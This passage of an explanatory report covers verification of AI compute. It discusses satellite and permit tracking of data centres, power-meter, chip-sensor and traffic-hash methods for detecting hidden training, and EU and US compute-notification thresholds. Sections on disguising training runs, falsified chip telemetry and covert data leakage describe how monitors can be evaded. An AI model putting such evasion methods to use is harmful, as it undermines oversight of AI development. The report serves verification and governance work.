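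Epoch AI estimated that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15% dates from the database's launch a year earlier. Some capacity may be missing because Epoch AI's researchers have not yet looked for it, rather than because it is hidden. They mostly work on the largest sites first, concentrate on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and began with the United States.

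### Checking announcements in Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with what companies and officials had said about them. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not an independent test of the method.

In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman and said that work had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna first said that the site would be operating by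 the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

At the first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, images revealed a possible permit breach. Musk's company, then called xAI, had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35, which the study calls a clear violation. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12. The extra turbines were unusually easy to detect because the site's location was well known, someone paid for a flight, and the permits set a number that anyone could check by counting.

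Estimates of the site's power were rougher. The cooling equipment suggested between 200 and 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. A substation still under construction gave a better estimate. It was about the same size as one the local utility had labelled 150 MW, and the utility later confirmed that it was adding another 150 MW.

### What thermal imaging adds

An ordinary satellite image shows that an operator has installed a chiller, but not whether it is running. Thermal images can help, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone footage to work out when a site has started up. Temperature readings over a whole day may also help, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that data centres may stay within a narrow temperature range because their chips run constantly.

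Satellites can now take thermal images too. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, released one of a site in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-metre resolution. The company says the image shows which parts of the site are active and which chillers and substations are under load. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, it also offers to detect from orbit when a data centre goes live. SatVu did not publish meter readings from Rockdale that would let anyone check its claims. The site is a Bitcoin mine, and even if the heat readings are accurate, they don't distinguish it from an AI data centre.

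### Official records

Governments can also require operators to report. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive applies to data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. They must report their energy and water use, waste heat use and computing capacity each year, according to the legal commentary website Mondaq. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1.27 kW before cooling, so the threshold equals about 390 H100s. The directive therefore covers sites about 25 times smaller than the 10,000 H100-equivalent sites that analysts can usually find by satellite.

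The first reports were due on 15 September 2024, and later ones are due each 15 May, according to EUDCA, an industry association. Compliance was poor at first. About 770 data centres had reported, or 36% of an estimated total of more than 2,000, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. EY's *First Technical Report* (2025) assessed the quality and completeness of the first round. Some governments weren't ready either. Irish authorities, for example, had difficulty collecting the information, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*.

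If the EU had treated every missing report as a sign of concealment, it would have had more than 1,200 sites to investigate, most of them presumably run by people who were late or didn't know about the rule. The number of sites that should have reported is also only an estimate, so officials did not have a complete list of them.

Outside researchers can't use the reports to check individual sites because the European Commission publishes only aggregated figures. The rules require the Commission to keep each site's data confidential, according to Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centres.

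The United States has no equivalent federal duty, so researchers there depend on local records. Many local governments put building and air-quality permits online, but practice varies. Requests to connect to the electricity grid would be especially useful, because a developer has to make one well before the site draws power, but only some utilities disclose them. The one in Memphis announced that xAI had asked for an extra 150 MW. According to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, researchers can download lists of planned power stations but not of planned data centres. Cleanview benefits from this gap because it sells data on such projects. It also says that developers often work through obscure holding companies for as long as they can, as Meta did with one called Wildcat LLC.

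### Small sites, shared buildings and private power

Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW rule of thumb depends on cooling towers, which are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. They calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building is suspicious, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW site, however, can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

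In practice, researchers miss much larger sites than this. Epoch AI warns that many data centres are below 100 MW and that some are too obscure to appear in the news or in databases. Some large buildings also lack the usual cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

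In a shared building, cooling equipment serves every tenant, so an analyst can estimate the load of the whole building but not how much of it comes from one customer's AI chips. A nearby substation may also supply an unrelated business.

A site with its own power station may not appear in a utility's records at first. But gas turbines have visible exhaust stacks and normally need an air-quality permit. xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line from Tennessee, in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A researcher who read only Tennessee's permits would have missed them. Epoch AI expects almost every data centre to connect to the grid eventually, which would require a substation and create a customer record at the utility.

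### The chance of finding a secret site

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what size of site searchers could find, but not the overall probability of finding one. Their 10 MW figure relies on a test of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

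A perfect score in a small test is weak evidence, because a classifier that recognised 30 sites out of 30 could still have a true miss rate of nearly one in ten. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't say how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres, which matters a great deal in a nationwide search.

The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic. It says the buildings are so generic that analysts may not be able to find even sites of 50 to 100 MW or more without knowing roughly where to look. The two views are easier to reconcile if recognising a data centre in an image is treated as a separate task from choosing which images to examine. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, covering a country the size of China once would cost about $144 million. A government with its own satellites wouldn't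 pay that price, but its analysts would still have to sort through the images.

Koopmanschap and Barten offer only a rough upper limit on the size of a deliberately hidden site. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI had not linked to a particular owner, so a hidden cluster could contain at most that remaining million. This limit rules out very little, because it is 100 times the size that satellites can usually find when there is no concealment.

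But a large secret site would leave other traces. By Epoch AI's cost model, a site with 100 MW of IT power would cost about $3.8 billion, and a project that expensive involves many suppliers and workers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so the suppliers' records could expose a hidden site. If the operator builds underground, governments already have geophysical methods for detecting excavation.

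### Whose chips, and for what

Even a well-measured site may have an unknown user. Epoch AI is confident enough to name Google as the owner of the chips in Omaha, but it marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangements for a particular building are often secret. To identify the responsible developer, a regulator would need the contract or the landlord's account records.

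A site's purpose can be unclear in early satellite images. In May 2024, an image of Ajman showed two fenced construction yards, five months before Khazna announced what it was building. Later construction images can reveal that a building is a data centre, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, because computers need cooling and a substation whatever they are used for.

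## Recognising AI training inside a known data centre

Satellite images and permits can reveal a data centre's size, but its operator could still claim to run only finished models while using the same chips to train a new one. To check that claim, a verifier, such as an inspectorate or other outside body, would need measurements from the site itself. In 2026 researchers studied measurements from the power supply, the chips' own sensors and the data traffic.

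### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. Each chip calculates how its share of the data should change the model. The chips then exchange results, update the model and start again. They draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results, so the group's total power draw rises and falls with each cycle.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle using published measurements. In the model, each cycle lasts between two-thirds of a second and two seconds. The calculation takes up 55% to 80% of that time, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. If the chips draw 10 MW at peak, the load drops by about 3 MW roughly once a second.

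Servers running inference constantly add new requests and drop finished ones, so their workload changes from step to step. Separate groups of servers aren't synchronised, so their fluctuations partly cancel. If 10,000 chips fluctuate independently, the combined fluctuation is only about 100 times that of one chip, compared with 10,000 times if they fluctuate in step.

A verifier could clamp a power meter around a supply cable and seal it against tampering, so that the operator would still control the chips but not the readings. The meter has to be fast enough to show how the load varies. If the load rose and fell once a second, a meter that took one reading a second would measure it at the same point in each cycle and record a constant load. Averaging over a full second would also hide the cycle, because every reading would include one peak and one trough.

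### Following a rhythm that drifts

The rhythm of a real training run varies. Each cycle lasts until the slowest chip has finished, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a test for a signal at one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm drifted by about 0.1 cycles per second and 23% when it drifted by about 0.4.

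They replaced it with a Viterbi tracker, a method already used in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. The program splits a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strong the signal is at 23 frequencies in each frame. It then picks one frequency per frame so that the resulting path has the highest possible score:

score = (sum of ln(strength at chosen frequency ÷ median strength in that frame) − frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

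A training run scores highly because a path can follow its strong signal as the signal drifts. Inference may also produce a strong signal in one frame, but the strongest signal in the next frame is often several steps away, and the path loses a point for each step. The verifier sets an alarm threshold that only 1% of innocent recordings exceed. In the simulations, the threshold was about 0.91, and one example of inference scored 0.73.

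Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker on simulated recordings of a whole data centre. Either a large training run or inference used 90% of the site's peak computing power. Small training jobs shared the remaining 10% in both sets of recordings, so the tracker had to pick out the main run. It detected every run with a drift of up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested. A benchmark test given the average power pattern of both sets detected every run, so a better detector could improve little on the tracker's results.

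Each set contained only 200 recordings, and the researchers set the threshold to allow at most two false alarms per set, or 1%. With so few recordings, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 2% or 3%.

The meter needs to take at least two readings a second (2 Hz) and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The 2 Hz figure is for a meter without an anti-aliasing filter, which removes signals too fast for the sampling rate. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

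### From five minutes to a whole day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. If 1% of the windows at an innocent site trigger an alarm, the site produces about three false alarms a day (288 × 0.01 = 2.88). If the windows are independent, a verifier that treated every alarm as a detection would have about a 94% chance of wrongly accusing the site on the first day.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore judge the run as a whole. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated innocent windows and turn the result into a factor:

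p = (1 + number of innocent windows that score at least as high) ÷ 5,001

factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The verifier starts from 1, multiplies by each window's factor, and raises the alarm when the product passes 1,000. A typical innocent window has a p of 0.5, which gives a factor of 0.71. A window that only 1% of innocent windows would match gives a factor of 5. Five of those in a row take the product to 3,125 and trigger the alarm. About five typical windows cancel out one window with a factor of 5.

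For an innocent site, the factors average no more than 1. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that their running product ever passes 1,000 to one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the test raised three false alarms. The guarantee assumes that the windows are independent, so equipment that produced a regular load for weeks could cause more false alarms.

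The whole-day test is most useful against an operator who tries to hide. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in all, and at 43 of them the tracker still caught at least 95% of windows. Two versions of one disguise were much more effective:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs flagged within an hour | 68% | 44% |
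| Runs flagged within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs flagged within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra computation needed | 267% | 93% |

Nearly all of the 13% of runs that escaped detection for a day under version 2 would probably have escaped however long the verifier watched. But the operator would need 93% more computation to escape this way. The earlier example of a 10^25 FLOP run, which needed 2,900 H100 chips for 100 days, would need about 5,600 chips for the same period, or 2,900 chips for 193 days.

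A government that badly wanted a secret model might accept that overhead. Kimpson and colleagues measured it on a very small language model, with 30 million parameters, and it may differ for large ones. Some tuning reduced the overhead from 93% to 81%, and an operator might find an untested disguise that reduces it further.

### What the meter could get wrong

The tracker detects a rhythm that activities other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including an ordinary program that repeats a similar cycle and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. They tested these loads with three detection rules that were more elaborate, and each wrongly labelled at least 97% of the recordings as training.

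Hardware can also produce a rhythm, and the power-management system of a real Nvidia A100 chip produced one within the range that the tracker searches. This should matter less at a large site, where the chips' power-management systems aren't synchronised. A verifier could catalogue the signals that come from each data centre's hardware, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their own instruments, but it would need access to the hardware.

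One of the five loads carried out every step of training and then discarded the result, so it drew the same power as real training. A faster meter wouldn't help distinguish them. An alarm therefore gives the verifier a reason to question the operator, but doesn't prove that anyone trained a model.

The tracker can also miss training whose chips aren't synchronised, or whose cycle is much faster or slower than the range it searches. This makes it less useful for detecting training spread over many sites. Some operators may install equipment that smooths their power draw to protect the electricity grid. The verifier would then have to place its meter closer to the chips.

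The most important limitation is that the recordings were simulated. Data centre operators treat detailed power measurements as proprietary, and Kimpson and colleagues did not have the equipment to make their own. They based the training half of their simulation on published measurements. They built the inference half themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings, although they deliberately made it noisy. The threshold depends on what recordings without training look like, so the 1% false-alarm rate is the less certain of the two main figures.

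### Measurements closer to the chips

Other researchers have measured real chips. Gargiulo and Kulp clipped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson used the same type of chip and probe to check whether the work matched the operator's declaration (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). Rahman and Tajdari relied on sensors built into the chips (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) concerns the data that enters and leaves the building.

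| Source | What it measures | What the verifier must trust | Main result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power draw of a whole site, at least twice a second | Its own sealed meter | At least 96% of undisguised runs caught, 1% false alarms | Simulated data |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip, 10 million times a second | Its own sealed probe | 97% accuracy | One real chip |
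| Kimpson | Current to one chip, 200,000 times a second | Its own probe and an honest reference recording | All 188 hidden episodes caught, one false alarm in 8.8 hours | One real chip |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine sensor readings per chip, once a second | The chip and the software that reports the readings | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false alarms | Nine models of real chip |
| Cankaya and colleagues | All data entering and leaving a site | Its own devices and the physical security of the site | No accuracy figure; does not identify training | Software simulation |

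Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted each recording into training, inference or other work, and they tested it on models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because activity dips briefly when the chip updates the model, which does not happen during inference. The classifier was still about 95% accurate with 38,000 readings a second, so a verifier could use a much slower probe than the one in the study.

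They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. A classifier given examples of the other three disguises, but not the one being tested, caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%, but caused some additional false alarms.

The 97% figure may not carry over to other recordings. Kimpson took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and ran them on his own recordings, which were made with different settings and a different AI model. One classifier mistook for training every recording of the model reading users' prompts, which is a normal part of inference. The other made this mistake only 2.4% of the time, but completely missed one disguised training run.

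Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The verifier records the work the operator has declared, and the monitor flags anything that looks different, an approach Scher and Thiergart had described earlier. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip ran inference for only 28 minutes of that time and was otherwise idle. The false alarm did not occur during inference, but 28 minutes is too short to rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour.

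The method's accuracy depends on the quality of the reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which a verifier would soon notice. It is more dangerous if the operator manages to include some training in the reference, because the monitor can then miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault.

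Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training runs. The tests have to include difficult cases, because a monitor that detects undisguised training can still miss a disguised run. The experiment used a single small model, but a commercial operator may serve many models, and the verifier would have to record them all. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but isn't itself a finding of wrongdoing.

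Rahman and Tajdari's method is the cheapest to install, because Nvidia chips already report power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings. They collected 1,404 runs on chips ranging from a laptop model to the B200, a data centre chip. Training made up 62% of the runs, a much larger share than a verifier would expect at a site declared for inference. If one chip in 100 were training, only about a quarter of the chips flagged would really be training, given the method's detection and false-alarm rates.

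Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises, which Rahman and Tajdari designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, with accuracy of at least 99.6%, partly because the chips have to exchange data.

The larger difficulty is that the operator's own software reads the sensors and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari say a verifier would need tamper-resistant readings, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that these do not yet exist. A cloud provider checking its customers is in a better position, because a customer controls only its own programs and can't alter the provider's readings.

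### Fingerprinting the data traffic

Cankaya and colleagues want to make it hard for an operator to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, rather than to recognise training.

One proposed device sits between the data centre and the outside world and computes hashes of all the data that passes through it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, but nobody can work out the data from it. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and checks the result.

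The verifier doesn't have to check everything. If a share f of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With one false record in 1,000, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the light in the cable, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the operator hasn't altered them. The device also strips the traffic of details that could carry hidden messages. When this requires random numbers, both sides help generate them so that neither can choose the result.

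Some information could still leak unnoticed in an AI model's answers to its users. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They assume that someone else has made sure the site has no other outside connection, and they have not yet built the device.

The traffic record would be a useful second test for a site that the power meter has flagged. Unlike a probe on a chip, it doesn't measure electricity, so a program that isn't training AI but has a similar power cycle would not trigger both tests for the same reason.

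### How much computation could stay hidden

If the rules allow small training runs but restrict large ones, the verifier also needs to know how much computation took place. Power use is a poor measure of this, because the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the data and the number format.

Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, and each unit could use 8 to 12 joules. The verifier has to accept any total up to 1,200 joules as consistent with the declaration. If the declared work used only 800, the operator could use the other 400 to run 50 undeclared units at 8 joules each without exceeding the limit.

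Kimpson and colleagues measured the actual ranges on A100 chips. In the worst case, a verifier with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. It is a cautious upper limit, but they also found a way to schedule work that hid at least 41%. When they placed the tightest restrictions on the operator and let the verifier repeat the declared work, the upper limit fell to 5.9%.

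Even that would let the operator of a large site hide a lot of computation. If the same percentage applied to 100,000 H100 chips, the operator could hide about 5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, five times as many as in the 10^25 FLOP example.

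## Training-compute thresholds and the duty to notify

Outsiders struggle to measure how much computation a data centre has done, so lawmakers have asked developers to calculate it themselves. Lawmakers set a threshold, counted in operations, and a developer whose training run exceeds it takes on extra duties. Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, those duties include notifying the European Commission. The developer holds most of the records needed to check its figure.

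### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission explains how it interprets these rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, images or video, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). There are exceptions, such as a model above this threshold that can only transcribe speech, an example quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

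The company that puts such a model on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must document it and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, the provider must also test it for dangerous weaknesses, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. In early 2025 the European Commission estimated that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros.

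The EU counts more computation toward a model's training total than researchers usually do. Published estimates often cover only the final run of pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the EU also counts fine-tuning, which is later training on narrower material, and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

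The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks start when the model passes the threshold or when it becomes known that it will. Developers have to reserve thousands of chips in advance for a training run of this size, so they normally know before the run ends that the model will pass the threshold. The law firm Freshfields therefore warns that a notification may be due during training. The notification must include the compute estimate and the method behind it.

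The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. If at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model, the Commission can presume that it has a high impact on the market. It can therefore designate a widely used model without proving how much computation went into it.

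### Two ways to do the sum

A developer can estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the utilisation and the length of the run. It can also start from the model. An AI language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

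For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

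Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, that comes to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 16% more than the previous estimate. Both estimates are well above the EU threshold.

The two methods agree here because Meta published the inputs. For most leading models, outsiders know neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens. If a developer releases a model for download, outsiders can count its parameters but still can't tell how many tokens it was trained on. A model with 400 billion parameters would be just under the threshold after training on 4 trillion tokens, but at more than three times the threshold after 15 trillion.

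Estimates must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have a true total of about 11 × 10^24, which is above the threshold. WilmerHale notes that providers must keep records of their method, and the Commission could examine these in a borderline case.

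### When someone else modifies the model

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains another developer's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the company can't find or estimate that figure, it uses one-third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

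The rule spares the many small firms that adapt models for their own customers, but it also sets a high limit for companies that modify the largest models. A company retraining Llama 3.1 405B would reach the one-third limit at about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the total that triggers a notification for a new model. Most modifications, including ones that remove a model's safeguards, take a small fraction of that. California's Senate Bill 1047, which never became law, would have set a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning.

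### American thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It required companies to tell the Department of Commerce about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the models and what safety tests had shown. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

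The order also required companies to report the location and capacity of any computing cluster in a single data centre that had fast internal connections and could perform 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, which draw roughly 140 MW, or about 50,000 in 8-bit. The order did not specify which number format to use. At 40% utilisation, the larger cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

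The cluster test was much easier to check than the model test. It applied whether or not anyone was training a model, so officials didn't have to know what the chips were doing, and sites of that size usually show up in satellite images and permits. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

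California and New York have since passed laws of their own, with the same threshold of 10^26 for a model.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| US executive order | 10^26 operations, or a cluster of 10^20 per second | Report to the Department of Commerce | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
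| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Write and follow a safety plan | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with more duties for firms above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety policies and a report on each new model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Register with the state and publish safety policies | Takes effect in January 2027 |

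SB 53 does not require a developer to tell California that a training run has passed 10^26 operations. The state learns of the model when the developer publishes its report, which may be months after training. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal an unreleased model, but only if its developer complies.

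### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the office can use in turn. It can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including the source code. It can then order a provider to comply, reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the same maximum for ignoring a demand for information, while Christoph puts it at 1% or €7.5 million.

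The office sent its first formal requests within a month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Some concerned the safety and security of advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission has not named them, and a request is not a finding that a company broke the rules.

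Officials can look for companies that haven't complied by listing the models on the market and checking which ones lack the training summary that every provider must publish. This takes little work, but it works only for models that are already public.

Notifications are harder for outsiders to check. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, but it does not appear to have published a count of notifications or any finding that a developer failed to notify it. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, so a very short list would be reason to ask why models were missing. A model's absence would not prove a violation, because providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

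### Finding a developer who stays silent

If a developer doesn't notify regulators, they may still hear about its model from businesses that build products on it. These businesses are entitled to technical documentation and can complain to the AI Office if they don't receive it. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened a reporting channel for them, along with tools for complaints and for whistleblowers. Employees are the most useful of these sources about compute, since they may know how many chips a training run used and for how long, while customers see only the finished product.

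Independent researchers can also help by estimating training compute from technical papers, a developer's known chip purchases and the power of its data centres. The scientific panel, which has 60 members, could turn such an estimate into a formal alert, and the Commission may then designate the model or ask its developer for records. Evaluating the model would help less, because tests can show what a model is able to do but not how many operations went into its training.

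The Commission's powers over model developers work best when it already knows which developers to ask. Mondaq describes inspections of premises and interviews only for AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, such as a chatbot made by the developer of the underlying model. For the models themselves, the equivalent powers are requests for documents and access. These provisions give an official who suspects an undeclared training run no clear right to enter the data centre and count chips, as a nuclear inspector can count fuel.

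A model that a company never releases is the hardest to detect. The Act's duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, so a developer outside the EU that uses its model only in-house may have no duty to notify. Regulators would have no customer complaints or missing summary to alert them, so they would have to rely on physical traces, the records of chip sellers and cloud providers, and whatever employees were willing to report.

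Staffing also limits how much the office can investigate. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

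### The case for counting operations

A regulator could instead test each model for dangerous abilities, however it was trained. Supporters of compute thresholds reply that someone has to decide which models to test, preferably before they exist. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training and check it afterwards. A compute threshold also leaves out nearly all universities and small companies, which can't afford training runs large enough to reach it.

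Tests can also miss abilities that nobody has thought to test for, a weakness that a threshold avoids. Small versions of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, could barely do arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers think such jumps are partly an effect of scoring. If a model receives no marks until its answer is exactly right, steady improvement can look sudden. Supporters of thresholds reply that exact answers are often what matters in practice.

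The article recommends using a compute threshold as a first filter, followed by closer examination, with a procedure for updating the number. It does not treat compute as a measure of danger. The Commission similarly calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

A developer can check afterwards how much compute it used by reading its own logs, but in experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, an outsider with only a power meter could not rule out a large amount of hidden work. For now, checking compute mostly means auditing the developer's records.

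### How efficiency lowers the bar

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If efficiency triples every year, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train would take 10^25 ÷ 3^3, or about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, three years later. Under this report's earlier assumptions, a 100-day training run would then need about 107 H100s instead of 2,900, roughly as many as fit in a shipping container.

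Estimates of the rate vary. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, guessed that the efficiency gain was about fourfold a year.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Needed after three years to match 10^25 FLOP |
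|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slow end (14 months) | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, central (8 months) | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Amodei | 4 times | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, fast end (5 months) | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^22 |

The result differs by a factor of 25 between the slow and fast ends of Epoch AI's range. The rate may also depend on a model's size. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) concluded in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the past improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, and that small models had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If so, the table overstates how quickly a small training run can catch up.
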